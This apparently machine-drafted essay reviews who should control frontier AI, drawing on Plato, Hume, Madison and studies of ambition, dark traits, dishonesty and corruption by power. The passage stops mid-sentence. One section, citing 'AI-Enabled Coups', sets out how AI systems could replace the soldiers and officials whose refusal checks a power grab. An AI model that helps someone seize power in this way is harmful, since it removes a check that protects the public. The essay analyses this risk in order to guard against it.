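# Choosing who controls advanced AI when wanting power may be a warning sign

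## The problem of choosing who controls advanced AI

A small number of people decide what the most capable AI systems learn, what those systems do and who can use them. Some run or own frontier AI companies, which develop these systems, and others are in government. Most of them sought their positions, and political writers since Plato have worried that wanting power is a reason to distrust the person who wants it.

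Ambition here means wanting a position of power, whatever the motive. This deliberately broad definition includes both people who like to dominate others and people who fear that somebody worse will get the job. It is therefore unclear how strong a warning sign ambition is, and the practical question is how to fill powerful positions when most of the candidates are ambitious.

### What control consists of

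Control over an advanced AI system comes down to four decisions:

- what to train: how much computing power to spend, on what data, and which abilities to aim for or leave out
- what to tell the model to do, which developers usually write down in a document called a constitution or model specification and then train the model to follow
- who may use it, and for what
- when to release it, and when to stop it

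The decision about what to tell the model probably has the most far-reaching consequences. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Such a project has to choose what to align its AI to. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on unclear parts of the constitution and on changes to it. Whoever has that final say controls the AI systems and, by default, the later systems those AIs build.

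Decisions about use and release overlap. A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* that almost all the major Chinese AI companies do this. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and Anthropic had published no weights by August 2026. A company that publishes weights permanently gives up its power to choose who uses the model and to switch it off. These decisions are judgement calls, and nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on whether to release the weights of GPT-2, one of its early language models. Altman, who runs OpenAI, recalls in *Our principles* that the company was nervous about releasing them. He now calls that worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading the company to release models step by step.

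Several positions carry some of these powers. A chief executive makes most day-to-day decisions. A controlling shareholder or a board can replace the chief executive, and a trustee, who holds powers for a stated purpose, may be able to replace the board. A minister can restrict a company or take it over, and the head of an agency may be able to test a model or block it. But formal power does not always bring real control. Forethought expects that, by default, a privately built AGI would be controlled by the chief executive or through the company's governance arrangements. It warns that even under those arrangements, a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them.

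### The old argument

In the first book of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, who thinks that rulers see their subjects the way shepherds see sheep, as something to fatten for profit. Socrates answers that every craft serves its object, as medicine serves the patient, and that the doctor's fee is a separate matter. Ruling is also a craft, so a ruler, as a ruler, serves the ruled. Nobody takes on other people's troubles for nothing, so rulers need wages, which can be money, honour, or a penalty for refusing. Good people don't want money or honour enough to rule for them, so they rule to avoid the penalty, which is chiefly being governed by someone worse. Socrates adds that this may be why people think it disgraceful "to seek office oneself and not await compulsion".

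Plato makes the point again, more strongly, in Book VII, where he says that the city whose rulers are least eager to rule is the best governed and the city with the most eager rulers is the worst. He is as concerned with the contest for office as with the character of those who seek it. When people with no good of their own treat office as the prize, they fight over it, and the fight destroys both them and the city. So he wants rulers who have a better life available outside office (philosophers, in his view) and who take their turn because they must.

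Someone has to compel reluctant people to rule, and a city that isn't already run on Plato's lines has nobody to do it. Anyone can also claim to fear that someone worse will rule. An executive who builds advanced AI because less careful people would otherwise build it first has the motive Plato considered respectable, but one who just wants power can give the same reason.

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume offered a way to design a government without having to tell honest people from knaves. He took up a maxim of earlier political writers that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave who pursues only his private interest. Hume thought the maxim was true in politics but false in fact. He reasoned that honour restrains people who act alone, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever serves it, and they soon learn to despise what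 opponents say. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest sways most members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest ones. Designers can follow the maxim without accusing anyone in particular.

Hume also observed in the essay that the power of the British crown was always held by one person, king or minister, and that such people differ in ambition, ability and courage. An amount of power that is too great for one person may therefore be too little for another, which bears on any position with a single holder. He expected large assemblies to vary much less.

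In a letter of 5 April 1887 in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Lord Acton quarrelled with his fellow historian Mandell Creighton, who wanted to judge popes and kings with a favourable presumption. Acton wanted the presumption to run against holders of power, and to grow stronger as their power grew. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote, adding that "Great men are almost always bad men". He thought this was true even of those who had influence without authority, and more so once authority had corrupted them. Acton was making two claims, one about what sort of people become great and one about what power does to them afterwards. His evidence was a list of names he picked himself, from Luther to Louis XIV, which can't separate the two claims.

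James Madison had kept them apart a century earlier. In *The Federalist 57* (1788) he gave a constitution two jobs: to find wise and virtuous rulers, and then to keep them virtuous while they hold office. For the keeping he relied most on short terms, because a representative who must soon face the voters has reason to remember them. (He meant frequent elections with re-election allowed. A term limit, which ends a person's time in a position after a fixed period or number of terms, is a different device.)

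His better-known answer is in *The Federalist 51*, which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison wanted to put ambitious people in separate offices rather than look for people without ambition. He would tie each one's personal interest to the powers of the office, so that rivalry would make up for "the defect of better motives". He set demanding conditions. Each office must be able to act independently. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for pay. They also need the legal means and the personal motive to resist the other offices, in proportion to the danger of attack. A board whose members owed their seats to the chief executive would not meet the condition on appointments.

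Plato's preference for reluctant rulers conflicts with Madison's plan to have ambition check ambition. If a company filled every seat with reluctant people, perhaps none of them would care enough about their own powers to defend them against the one ambitious person who got through. Madison's scheme works only if ambitious people hold several seats at once and remain rivals, since they could instead agree to share the gains.

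### Three hypotheses

Behind the old argument are three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Self-selection: dangerous people come forward more often. Self-selection is the process by which people decide for themselves whether to come forward for a position.
- Contest: among the people who come forward, contests favour the dangerous ones, perhaps because a readiness to deceive helps a candidate win.
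- Corruption: power changes whoever holds it, including people who were harmless when they arrived.

Discussing self-selection and contests requires a definition of "dangerous", and psychologists have mostly used the dark triad, three overlapping personality traits. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes narcissism as an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration; Machiavellianism as a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends; and psychopathy as a combination of callousness, lack of guilt, boldness and impulsiveness. All three are matters of degree. People who score high on them tend to score low on honesty-humility, a personality dimension that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed.

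Althaus and Baumann suspect that narcissism and Machiavellianism make people want power and also help them get it, which would make both the self-selection and the contest hypotheses true. They treat the historical cases with caution because historians may see dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good.

All three hypotheses predict bad people in office. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare candidates with similar people who did not run, winners with losers, and the same people before and after they gained power.

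An invented example shows how both selection and corruption can leave dangerous people in power. Suppose 2% of people are dangerous, and that they are three times as likely as others to become candidates and, once in a contest, twice as likely to win. Then about 6% of candidates and 11% of winners are dangerous. If holding power then makes one in ten of the other winners dangerous, the share among office-holders rises to about 20%. Choosing office-holders by lottery from the whole population would lower it to about 12%, because a lottery removes the effects of self-selection and contests but not the effect of holding power. Preventing power from corrupting anyone would lower it to about 11%. On these figures neither remedy is clearly better, and with different figures one of them could be nearly useless. Even without a remedy, about four in five office-holders are not dangerous, so treating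 every ambitious person as a menace would be wrong most of the time.

The main remedies line up with the hypotheses roughly like this:

| Remedy | What it does | Hypothesis it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Tests or investigates candidates to exclude those likely to abuse the position | Self-selection, contest |
| Lottery (sortition) | Fills the position by chance | Self-selection, contest |
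| Term limit | Ends a person's time in the position after a fixed period or number of terms | Corruption |
| Rotation | Passes the position among several people in a fixed order or at fixed intervals | Corruption |
| Shared power (collective leadership) | Gives several people the top authority jointly, so that none can act alone | Corruption |

Some of these remedies only partly address the problem of selecting people who want power. A lottery among volunteers doesn't prevent self-selection, because people still choose whether to enter. Term limits lead to more frequent contests, which is a drawback if contests favour the wrong people. Shared power limits the damage a badly chosen person can do, whatever made that person dangerous.

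### Why AI may raise the stakes

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume was struck by how easily a few people govern many. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, because there are more of them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. This applies to despots too. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

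Anyone who wants to seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, has so far needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and a leader who knows this has a reason to hold back. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems can do the same work, the leader no longer needs these people. The AI systems could refuse too, but only if their developers built them that way. The check on the leader would then depend on what a few people write in a model specification, rather than on the consciences of many.

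This makes the character of whoever is in charge matter more. Althaus and Baumann think a leader's personality can make a substantial difference at least in autocratic regimes, where fewer people can say no. If AI replaced the people who can say no, more positions would resemble those of autocrats. Madison's remedy would also work less well if one office had far stronger AI than the others, because the other officeholders may have the ambition to resist but not the means. Althaus and Baumann also worry, though they admit this is speculative, that technology could free a ruler from even the limit of a human lifespan.

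How far this goes depends on how fast AI improves. Forethought considers an extreme case, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. It allows that competitors might soon catch up, or that bottlenecks might slow everything down. It also thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to reach that position, because the company's own government has far more force and can step in. The argument about dependence doesn't require such an extreme case, only AI good enough to replace the particular people whose refusal would stop a seizure of power, and that may be quite a small group. For now, AI companies rely on engineers, chip suppliers and governments that tolerate them, so plenty of people can still refuse.

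The people who run AI companies have themselves warned about concentrated control. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* contains a commitment against power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals", and Altman has written that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". In an August 2026 interview reported by Wheatley, Altman was concerned that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that everyone else would lose their say. He added that fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to this, because frightened people will trade liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has pressed for more government regulation. If so, the two disagree about how much of the power to stop a model should belong to the state.

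Statements like these are weak evidence about a leader, because both sincere and insincere leaders would have good reasons to make them. Accepting a limit that somebody else can enforce would be more informative, because the leader has to give something up.

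## Who comes forward for positions of power

To test the self-selection hypothesis, researchers have to measure the character of ordinary citizens and find out which of them want office. *Too honest and humble to run for office* (Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025) did this by surveying 11,610 people online in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland in 2022.

Each person took a personality test with four statements for each of six traits, including honesty-humility. They also said whether they had ever thought of running for political office, whether they felt qualified, whether anyone had asked them to run, and whether they had run. The researchers estimated how the chance of answering yes to each question varied with honesty-humility among people who were alike in the other five traits and in age, gender, education, income, political interest and a few other respects.

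| | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility | Change from the 25th to the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought of running | 38% | 13% | 6 points lower |
| Felt at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | 9 points lower |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% | 2 points lower |
| Had run | 21% | 2% | 3 points lower |

On every question, people low in honesty-humility were more likely to say yes. None of the other five traits was as consistently linked to ambition.

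Comparing the two ends of the scale makes the effect look larger than it is for most people. The difference between someone at the 25th percentile (4.5 out of 7) and someone at the 75th (6 out of 7) matters little, as the last column shows. Gender matters about as much. Women were 7 points less likely than men to have thought of running and 13 points less likely to feel qualified. The link between score and having run is also steepest at the bottom of the scale, so it mostly reflects people with very low scores.

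There are other reasons for caution. The respondents were not a random sample but came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for gender, age and education. They were describing themselves, and four statements give only a rough measure of a trait. "Thought of running" includes everyone who said it had crossed their mind, and only about 2% had thought of it many times. About one person in fifteen claimed to have run for office, which seems high even if most ran for local councils. Careless answers could explain part of this. Someone who ticked boxes at random would claim to have run half the time, and would score about 4 on honesty-humility, below the average of 5.1. Such answers could therefore make people who run for office appear lower in honesty-humility than they are.

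A single survey also can't show whether less honest people go into politics or politics makes people less honest. Van de Wardt and colleagues think the second is less likely, because personality changes little after about age 30.

The figures on who gets asked to run for office are relevant to Plato's preference for rulers who wait to be compelled. The researchers asked only people who had never run whether they had been invited to, and those low in honesty-humility were still more likely to have been invited. Within single countries, the link was often too weak to be statistically significant. The survey doesn't show whether recruiters like such people or such people make themselves visible to recruiters. Either way, filling positions by invitation would not avoid self-selection, because people can seek invitations.

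### Dark traits and some contrary findings

Blais and Pruysers found in *The power of the dark side* (2017) that students high in Machiavellianism and narcissism, two of the dark triad traits, were more likely to think themselves qualified for a political career and to expect to succeed in it.

Machiavellianism and narcissism may go with wanting different things from office. *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019) found that Machiavellians liked the tasks of campaigning and expected to win. Narcissists had thought about running and felt qualified, but they were less interested than other people in the work of a campaign. A long and tedious route to office might therefore put off narcissists and leave Machiavellians with fewer rivals.

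*The Dark is Rising* (Peterson and Palmer, 2021), a later survey of 804 people on Amazon's online work platform, also measured a "light triad": faith in humanity, belief in the worth of every person, and a refusal to treat people as mere means. People at the top of the combined dark scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the bottom to have thought many times about running for office, while scores on the light scale made no difference. People at the top of the dark scale were also about 40 points more likely than those at the bottom to feel qualified, compared with a difference of about 10 points on the light scale.

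Those effects are enormous and probably overstated. The three dark traits correlated with one another at between 0.81 and 0.89, so high that they were hardly distinguishable in the survey. People high in Machiavellianism also reported more charitable activity. Manipulative people may join more activities of every kind, or some respondents may have agreed with survey statements regardless of their content, which would have raised both their dark trait scores and their reported ambition.

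Candidates for the Danish parliament, however, rated themselves higher in honesty-humility than the general population did (Schumacher and Zettler 2019). Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that politicians may flatter themselves in such surveys. They also suggest that people low in honesty-humility may be common in local politics but drop out before reaching parliament. If so, competition for national office would undo some of the harm of self-selection, at least in Denmark.

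Clifford, Kirkland and Simas (2019) found that more empathetic Americans were more likely to have political ambitions and to run for office. So caring about other people is also a reason to seek it.

Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), looked up the scores that Swedish politicians had received when the army tested them as conscripts. On average, the politicians had scored higher in both intelligence and leadership than the people they represented. An able politician can still be dishonest, so this doesn't contradict the findings on honesty. But it does suggest that a rule against ambitious candidates might exclude many able people, as it would have in Sweden.

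### A pool of volunteers

Self-selection of this size could more than double the share of dangerous people among volunteers, compared with the population. Suppose that 10% of people are dangerous, and that 38% of dangerous people volunteer for a position but only 13% of others do. Out of 1,000 people, 38 of the 100 dangerous people and 117 of the other 900 would volunteer. Dangerous people would then make up 38 of the 155 volunteers, or about 25%.

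The rates of 38% and 13% are used here only as an illustration. They are the shares of people at the two ends of the honesty-humility scale who had thought of running for office, which takes much less commitment than volunteering. Most people who score low in honesty-humility are not seriously dangerous.

What matters in the calculation is how many times likelier dangerous people are to volunteer. If *b* is the dangerous share of the population and *r* is that ratio, the dangerous share of volunteers is

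*br* / (*br* + 1 − *b*)

With a ratio of 2.9, as in the example, 10% becomes 25%, but with a ratio of 1.3 it becomes only 13%. A modest ratio is quite plausible because the differences across the middle of the honesty-humility scale are small.

In the example, 62 of the 845 people who don't volunteer are dangerous, or about 7%. An organisation that recruited only reluctant people would get a better pool than one that took volunteers, but not a much better one than the population as a whole.

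### Why the direction depends on the institution

The evidence so far relies on what people say about themselves. Economists avoid this problem by using games in which people can cheat for money and nobody can prove it.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, used one at the University of Copenhagen. A student thinks of a number from 1 to 6, watches a die roll on the screen, and then reports the number they had in mind. A match wins 2 kroner (about $0.33). No single roll can expose a liar, but the students played 40 rounds, and an honest player matches only about one time in six. If a player cheats on a share θ of the rolls and always claims a match when cheating, the expected share of matches is 1/6 + (5/6)θ. Turning this round gives an estimate of the cheat rate:

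θ = (6/5) × (reported matches / 40 − 1/6)

A student who reports 20 matches, for example, has an estimated cheat rate of 0.4.

The 862 students, who were studying law, economics or political science, cheated on 42% of rolls on average. Those who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated on 36%, and the rest on 46%. So in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries, the students who wanted to work for the state were more honest on average.

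In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. About a third reported totals that an honest player would reach less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

Hanna and Wang also tested whether the dice game predicted dishonesty at work, using 165 government nurses whose attendance other researchers had been checking at random for two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Cheating at dice is therefore some evidence about conduct at work, though very little about any particular nurse.

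Wanting a government job is a weak form of ambition, since many applicants just want a secure income. The Ukrainian evidence concerns jobs with more power over other people. In *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, Gans-Morse (2021) asked 576 students at an elite law academy how likely they were to choose various careers, including judge, prosecutor and investigator. The students also played the dice game and a bribery game, in which a "citizen" could offer a "bureaucrat" money for a permit, and received a small sum that they could keep or give to charity.

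Ukrainian students whose preference for a public career was one standard deviation stronger had a cheat rate about 6 percentage points higher. They were also about 6 points more likely to offer or accept a bribe, and they gave about 5 points less of their money to charity. Wanting to be a private lawyer was not linked to any of these behaviors. Still, preference for a public career accounted for only about 4% of the variation in cheating, so a student who hoped to become a judge was not much more likely than a classmate to cheat.

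A simple model of Hanna and Wang's helps to explain why the direction varies. A person prefers a government job if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*)

Here *k* is government pay, *f*(*A*) is what someone of ability *A* could earn in private business, and *g* is the value to them of whatever else the job offers. This value rises with *P*, how much the person cares about serving the public, and with *C*, how willing they are to cheat. So government work attracts both public-spirited and corrupt people, and the mix depends on how much the job offers each of them.

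Danish officials rarely take bribes and earn less than they could in business, so a dishonest student who wants money would do better in business. Barfort and colleagues found that students who cared most about pay cheated more and tended to avoid public service, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and favoured it. These two motives accounted for about 30% of the difference in honesty between students who wanted public jobs and those who did not. When students chose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. In Ukraine official pay is also low, but journalists regularly report on judges whose cars cost several times their annual salary.

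A country's level of corruption doesn't by itself determine whether honest or dishonest people seek public jobs. Russia ranked slightly worse than Ukraine for corruption in 2017, yet Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, found that Russian students who preferred public jobs cheated and bribed less than their peers and gave more away. If honest people enter the Russian civil service and it is still corrupt, the job may be changing them.

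Evidence on real careers in China again supports the pessimistic view. Liu, Peng and Wang (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples*, ran plagiarism-detection software on about half a million graduate dissertations. Of the public officials, 19% had copied more than 15% of their text, the usual limit for awarding a degree, compared with 14% of their private-sector counterparts. Universities later adopted the software, which reduced copying, but students who copied more were still more likely than their classmates to enter public service.

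The Chinese study gives some reason not to treat ambition itself as the warning sign. Liu and colleagues tested 387 applicants for a job at a legal research institute. Those who had plagiarised more in their dissertations also claimed more lucky dice rolls years later. But in this group, plagiarism was not correlated with ambition as a personality trait.

All these studies compare people who want or enter different jobs. *Public sector honesty and corruption*, a field study in 40 countries, instead compared the behaviour of people already working in the public and private sectors. It found no overall difference in honesty, though public workers were more honest in some countries and less honest in others. The results consistently failed to support selection as the explanation for these differences, and suggested that each country's public-sector culture was responsible. This is a serious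 problem for generalising from students. They may not end up in the careers they say they want, or the workplace may remove whatever differences people bring to it.

The top job at a frontier AI company fits neither the Danish nor the Indian pattern, because it can bring great wealth and wide discretion along with a plausible claim to be serving humanity. By Hanna and Wang's reasoning, it should attract both public-spirited people and people willing to cheat, but we can't estimate the proportions from studies of civil servants. For companies, Liu and colleagues cite Fisman and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation between plagiarism in doctoral dissertations and corporate wrongdoing among 271 leaders of listed firms. This suggests that dishonest leaders stay dishonest, but it isn't evidence that leadership attracts dishonest people.

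### An experiment with stealable money

Comparisons between countries can't prove that a chance of illegal gain attracts dishonest people, because countries differ in too many other ways. Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues therefore set up two small jobs in a Bogotá laboratory and varied one feature of one job (*Self-Selection into Corruption*, 2020).

The 398 students first played a dice game that measured their honesty, then chose between two jobs. One was to add up numbers for two minutes, for a fixed sum plus a bonus for each correct answer. The other was to divide 14,000 pesos (about $4.50) among five charities, for a fixed fee. In some sessions, students who chose the charity job would get seven toy banknotes representing money that the researchers would donate later. In others, they would get seven real banknotes. Either way, they worked in private cubicles and sealed the notes in envelopes.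 Nobody told them they could keep some of the money, but it was easy to work out.

With toy notes, 32% of students chose the charity job. Real money lowered this by about 10 points. The share fell by 17 points among students with believable dice totals and rose by 6 among those whose totals an honest player would almost never reach. The pool therefore changed more because honest students stayed away than because dishonest ones came forward. Brassiolo and colleagues suspect that honest students worried that taking a job where others would steal would trouble their conscience or hurt their reputation.

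Seven in ten of the students who took the job with real money kept some of it, and together they kept about 45% of the fund. The job may have attracted thieves, or real money may tempt most people. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran further sessions in which students chose the charity job when it came with toy notes, and only then learned that the notes would be real. These students faced the same temptation but had not chosen it, and only about one in ten kept anything. By this estimate, selection raised the share of students who stole by about 60 percentage points, while temptation raised it by about 5, an effect that could easily be due to chance.

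This is the cleanest evidence for self-selection, and it suggests that the people who take a job can matter more than the temptations in it. But the comparison between selection and temptation comes from 111 people, of whom only about 27 had chosen the job knowing that the money was real, and the stakes were less than $5. Officials also have years to get used to the idea of stealing, while the students who got real notes without warning had little time to do so.

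Adjusting for the dice scores also hardly changes the effect of selection, which stays at about 60 points. So the students who chose the job with real money differed from the others in some way that the dice game didn't capture. Perhaps they had spotted the opportunity and meant to use it. If so, a general test of honesty would have missed most of them.

The abstract of the published version, *Self-Selection into corruption* (2021), still reports that the job with real money attracted the most dishonest students and repelled the most honest, but it no longer mentions that selection outweighed temptation.

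### Power for service and power for status

Some ambitious people want power to serve others in a way they already have in mind. Other people want it for status, meaning the rank, attention and deference that a position brings. Surveys that measure only whether people have thought of running for office count both groups together, because both would truthfully say yes.

The designers of the honesty-humility test count the pursuit of status and power as a form of greed, which lowers a person's score. People who want status can be expected to want high-status positions more than others do, so part of the link between low honesty-humility and ambition is close to true by definition. The link is therefore weaker evidence that ambitious people lie or cheat than the name of the trait suggests.

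Asking people about their motives helps predict honesty in some places and not in others. Barfort and colleagues found that Danish students who scored higher on a standard questionnaire on motivation for public service cheated less. In Ukraine, Gans-Morse found no link between scores on a similar questionnaire and cheating at dice. The students there who wanted to be judges and prosecutors rated themselves as slightly more service-minded than their classmates, and some may have believed it, but they gave less to charity.

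Organisations can also try to influence which motive brings people forward. In *Good Politicians* (2025), Saad Gulzar and Muhammad Yasir Khan report testing this in 192 Pakistani villages before local council elections. They told some villagers that office was a way to help others, and some that it would bring them respect and status. Some people heard the message in public and others in private.

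Villagers who heard a public message about helping others were more likely to run for office than those who heard a public message about status. The councils' later actions also matched villagers' wishes more closely where the researchers had stressed helping others. When people heard the messages in private, the choice of message made no difference.

The contrast between public and private suggests that the villagers already knew a councillor can help people, and that the public message mattered because their neighbours heard it too. Running for office then looked like an offer to serve. An organisation that wants service-minded candidates should therefore describe the job as a way to help people, and do so in public rather than privately to each candidate, so that everyone can later hold the winner to it.

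It also makes the two motives harder to tell apart. If people come forward to serve only when others are listening, some presumably want to be respected for serving, which is a wish for status. The villagers still got better policies. So when choosing someone for a position, whether candidates want status may matter less than what they would have to do to earn it.

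## Who wins, and what holding power does to them

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence from leadership effectiveness. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* defines emergence as becoming influential in a group and taking the leading role. Effectiveness is how well a person then does the job. A trait that helps only with emergence helps people win positions without benefiting the group.

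### What contests reward

Narcissism seems to be such a trait. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people, mostly students in group exercises, and found a small correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Someone in the more narcissistic half of a group has about a 55% chance of being in the half that others find more leaderlike, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

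The correlation was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, though the second figure comes from five samples and the difference may be due to chance. The correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was practically zero (0.03), but it rose to 0.29 when leaders rated themselves.

Narcissists may win because they are outgoing. Narcissism has a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion has one of 0.33 with emergence. The effect of narcissism among equally extraverted people is then

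(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

which is close to zero. A contest that gave less weight to talking confidently in front of strangers should therefore remove most of the narcissists' advantage. But *Leader emergence*, which reports three studies of four-person discussions without an appointed leader, found in two of them that the part of narcissism concerned with power predicted who emerged even among people with similar scores on extraversion and the other main personality traits. The third study found that narcissists also stood out in a group of executives, with experts doing the rating. A single score for narcissism may hide the part that matters most here.

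A correlation of 0.16 also matters more at the top than in the middle. Suppose leadership goes to the one person in a thousand who seems most leaderlike, and the correlation holds all the way up. About 7% of these leaders would be more than two standard deviations above the population average in narcissism, compared with about 2.3% of the population. With a correlation of 0.09, the share of leaders would be about 4%. Nobody has checked whether the correlation holds that far up, and very narcissistic people might put others off before reaching the top.

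Some narcissism may even be useful. In six further samples, with 1,713 working adults whose supervisors had rated their leadership, Grijalva and colleagues found that ratings were highest for people with middling narcissism scores. They suggest that mild narcissism shows up as confidence in one's ability to influence people, and that showing off and exploiting others appear only at higher levels. But this pattern accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in ratings, and in four of the six samples it could have been due to chance.

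### Psychopathy and the harm that ratings miss

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) pooled 92 studies to test whether leaders are unusually psychopathic. As Landay and Harms summarise the results, people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective in the role. Their employees strongly disliked them. Credé said in a release from Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite, although headlines have claimed that one chief executive in five is a psychopath. Almost all of this research concerns milder tendencies than a clinician would diagnose.

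*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, found a correlation of 0.13 between psychopathic traits and the number of leadership positions a person had held. The link was strongest for boldness (0.15) and weakest for coldheartedness (0.05). As with narcissism, contests seem to reward an attractive trait that often comes with a dangerous one.

According to the abstract that Medical Brief reprinted, men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly better as leaders. Women with stronger tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, but were rated worse in the role. Selectors therefore appear to judge these tendencies more harshly in women than in men.

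Who does the choosing may also matter. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention* cites a meta-analysis that linked psychopathy to the number of positions people had held, but not to whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. Mercadante and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason. In studies with more than 1,200 participants, managers who liked to dominate saw subordinates with dark traits as useful for their own goals. Such a manager might well promote someone whom colleagues would have passed over.

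Effectiveness ratings mostly measure whether a leader gets results, which a leader can do while mistreating or deceiving people. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) pooled 24 samples and found a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, nearly three times the correlation for leader emergence. Part of this may be bias in the ratings, because people who suffer under a boss are likely to call the boss narcissistic too. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* avoided that problem by having supervisors rate their own psychopathy and subordinates rate how self-serving the supervisors were. The correlation was lower, at 0.24. Sui and Ma (2026) found that all three dark triad traits predict workplace bullying, psychopathy most strongly, though results varied widely across the studies they pooled.

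Contests, then, give dark traits only a slight advantage, but these traits do more to predict how leaders treat the people below them.

### Chief executives and founders

Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so many studies use indirect signs of narcissism, such as the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report. Honsová and colleagues (2026) reviewed 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and how their companies fared. The results depended heavily on how narcissism was measured, so someone could support the claim that it helps companies or the claim that it hurts them by choosing the method. Studies that used the executives' own answers tended to find weak or harmful effects, those that used other people's ratings found small benefits, and those that used indirect signs had inconsistent results.

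Founders don't need anyone to appoint them, but their companies have to survive. Brownell (2026), a small study of 52 teams at new companies, found that a founder's narcissism helped the team survive by reducing burnout, while a founder's psychopathy made survival less likely. If this is true more widely, founders of surviving companies will tend to be more narcissistic than founders of failed ones, even if nobody preferred narcissistic founders.

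Diller and colleagues (2021) found that dark traits are more common at higher levels of leadership. That could be because people with these traits win promotion, or because promotion brings the traits out. The same uncertainty applies to overconfidence. Fast and colleagues (2012) found that power makes people overconfident, so an overconfident chief executive may have been less overconfident before getting the job.

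### Handing out power at random

Researchers can separate the effect of power from the character of those who get it by giving power to people who neither sought nor won it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with students at a Swiss business school.

In the first experiment, 162 of 478 students were randomly chosen as leaders and the rest became followers. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide real money. Leaders could keep the standard division, give up a little to help their followers, or take more at their followers' expense. For every 5 points a leader gained by taking more, the followers lost 6 in total, so the group as a whole lost. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which tripled both the gain and the damage of the ordinary selfish choice.

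With one follower and three options, about 39% of leaders made a selfish choice. Giving leaders either three followers or a fourth option raised this to about 60%, and giving them both raised it to 78%.

The second experiment, with 240 students, followed leaders over several stages and gave them a standard of conduct. Weeks beforehand, the students took a personality test that measured honesty, among other traits, and gave saliva samples to measure their testosterone. On the day of the experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% named the selfish option, and the researchers announced the result. Then 168 students, again chosen at random, served as leaders for three stages of five decisions each. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option.

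| Choice | Leader receives | Each follower receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 70 |
| Generous | 90 | 90 |
| Selfish, one follower | 150 | 10 |
| Selfish, three followers | 150 | 50 |
| Very selfish, three followers | 250 | 10 |

Leaders earned $59 on average, with each hundred points worth $2. Among leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader with more power would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while the chance for leaders with little power stayed at about 14%.

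More honest students made fewer selfish choices at the start, but power increased their selfishness by about as much as everyone else's. Choosing honest leaders would therefore have helped at first, but power would still have made them more selfish. Testosterone made no clear difference by itself, but power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as much as those with low testosterone, after accounting for sex. Only 72 leaders received extra power, which is few for a finding of this kind, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

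Bendahan and colleagues explain the main result with a model in which a leader chooses how much to take, *x*, and gets a benefit of

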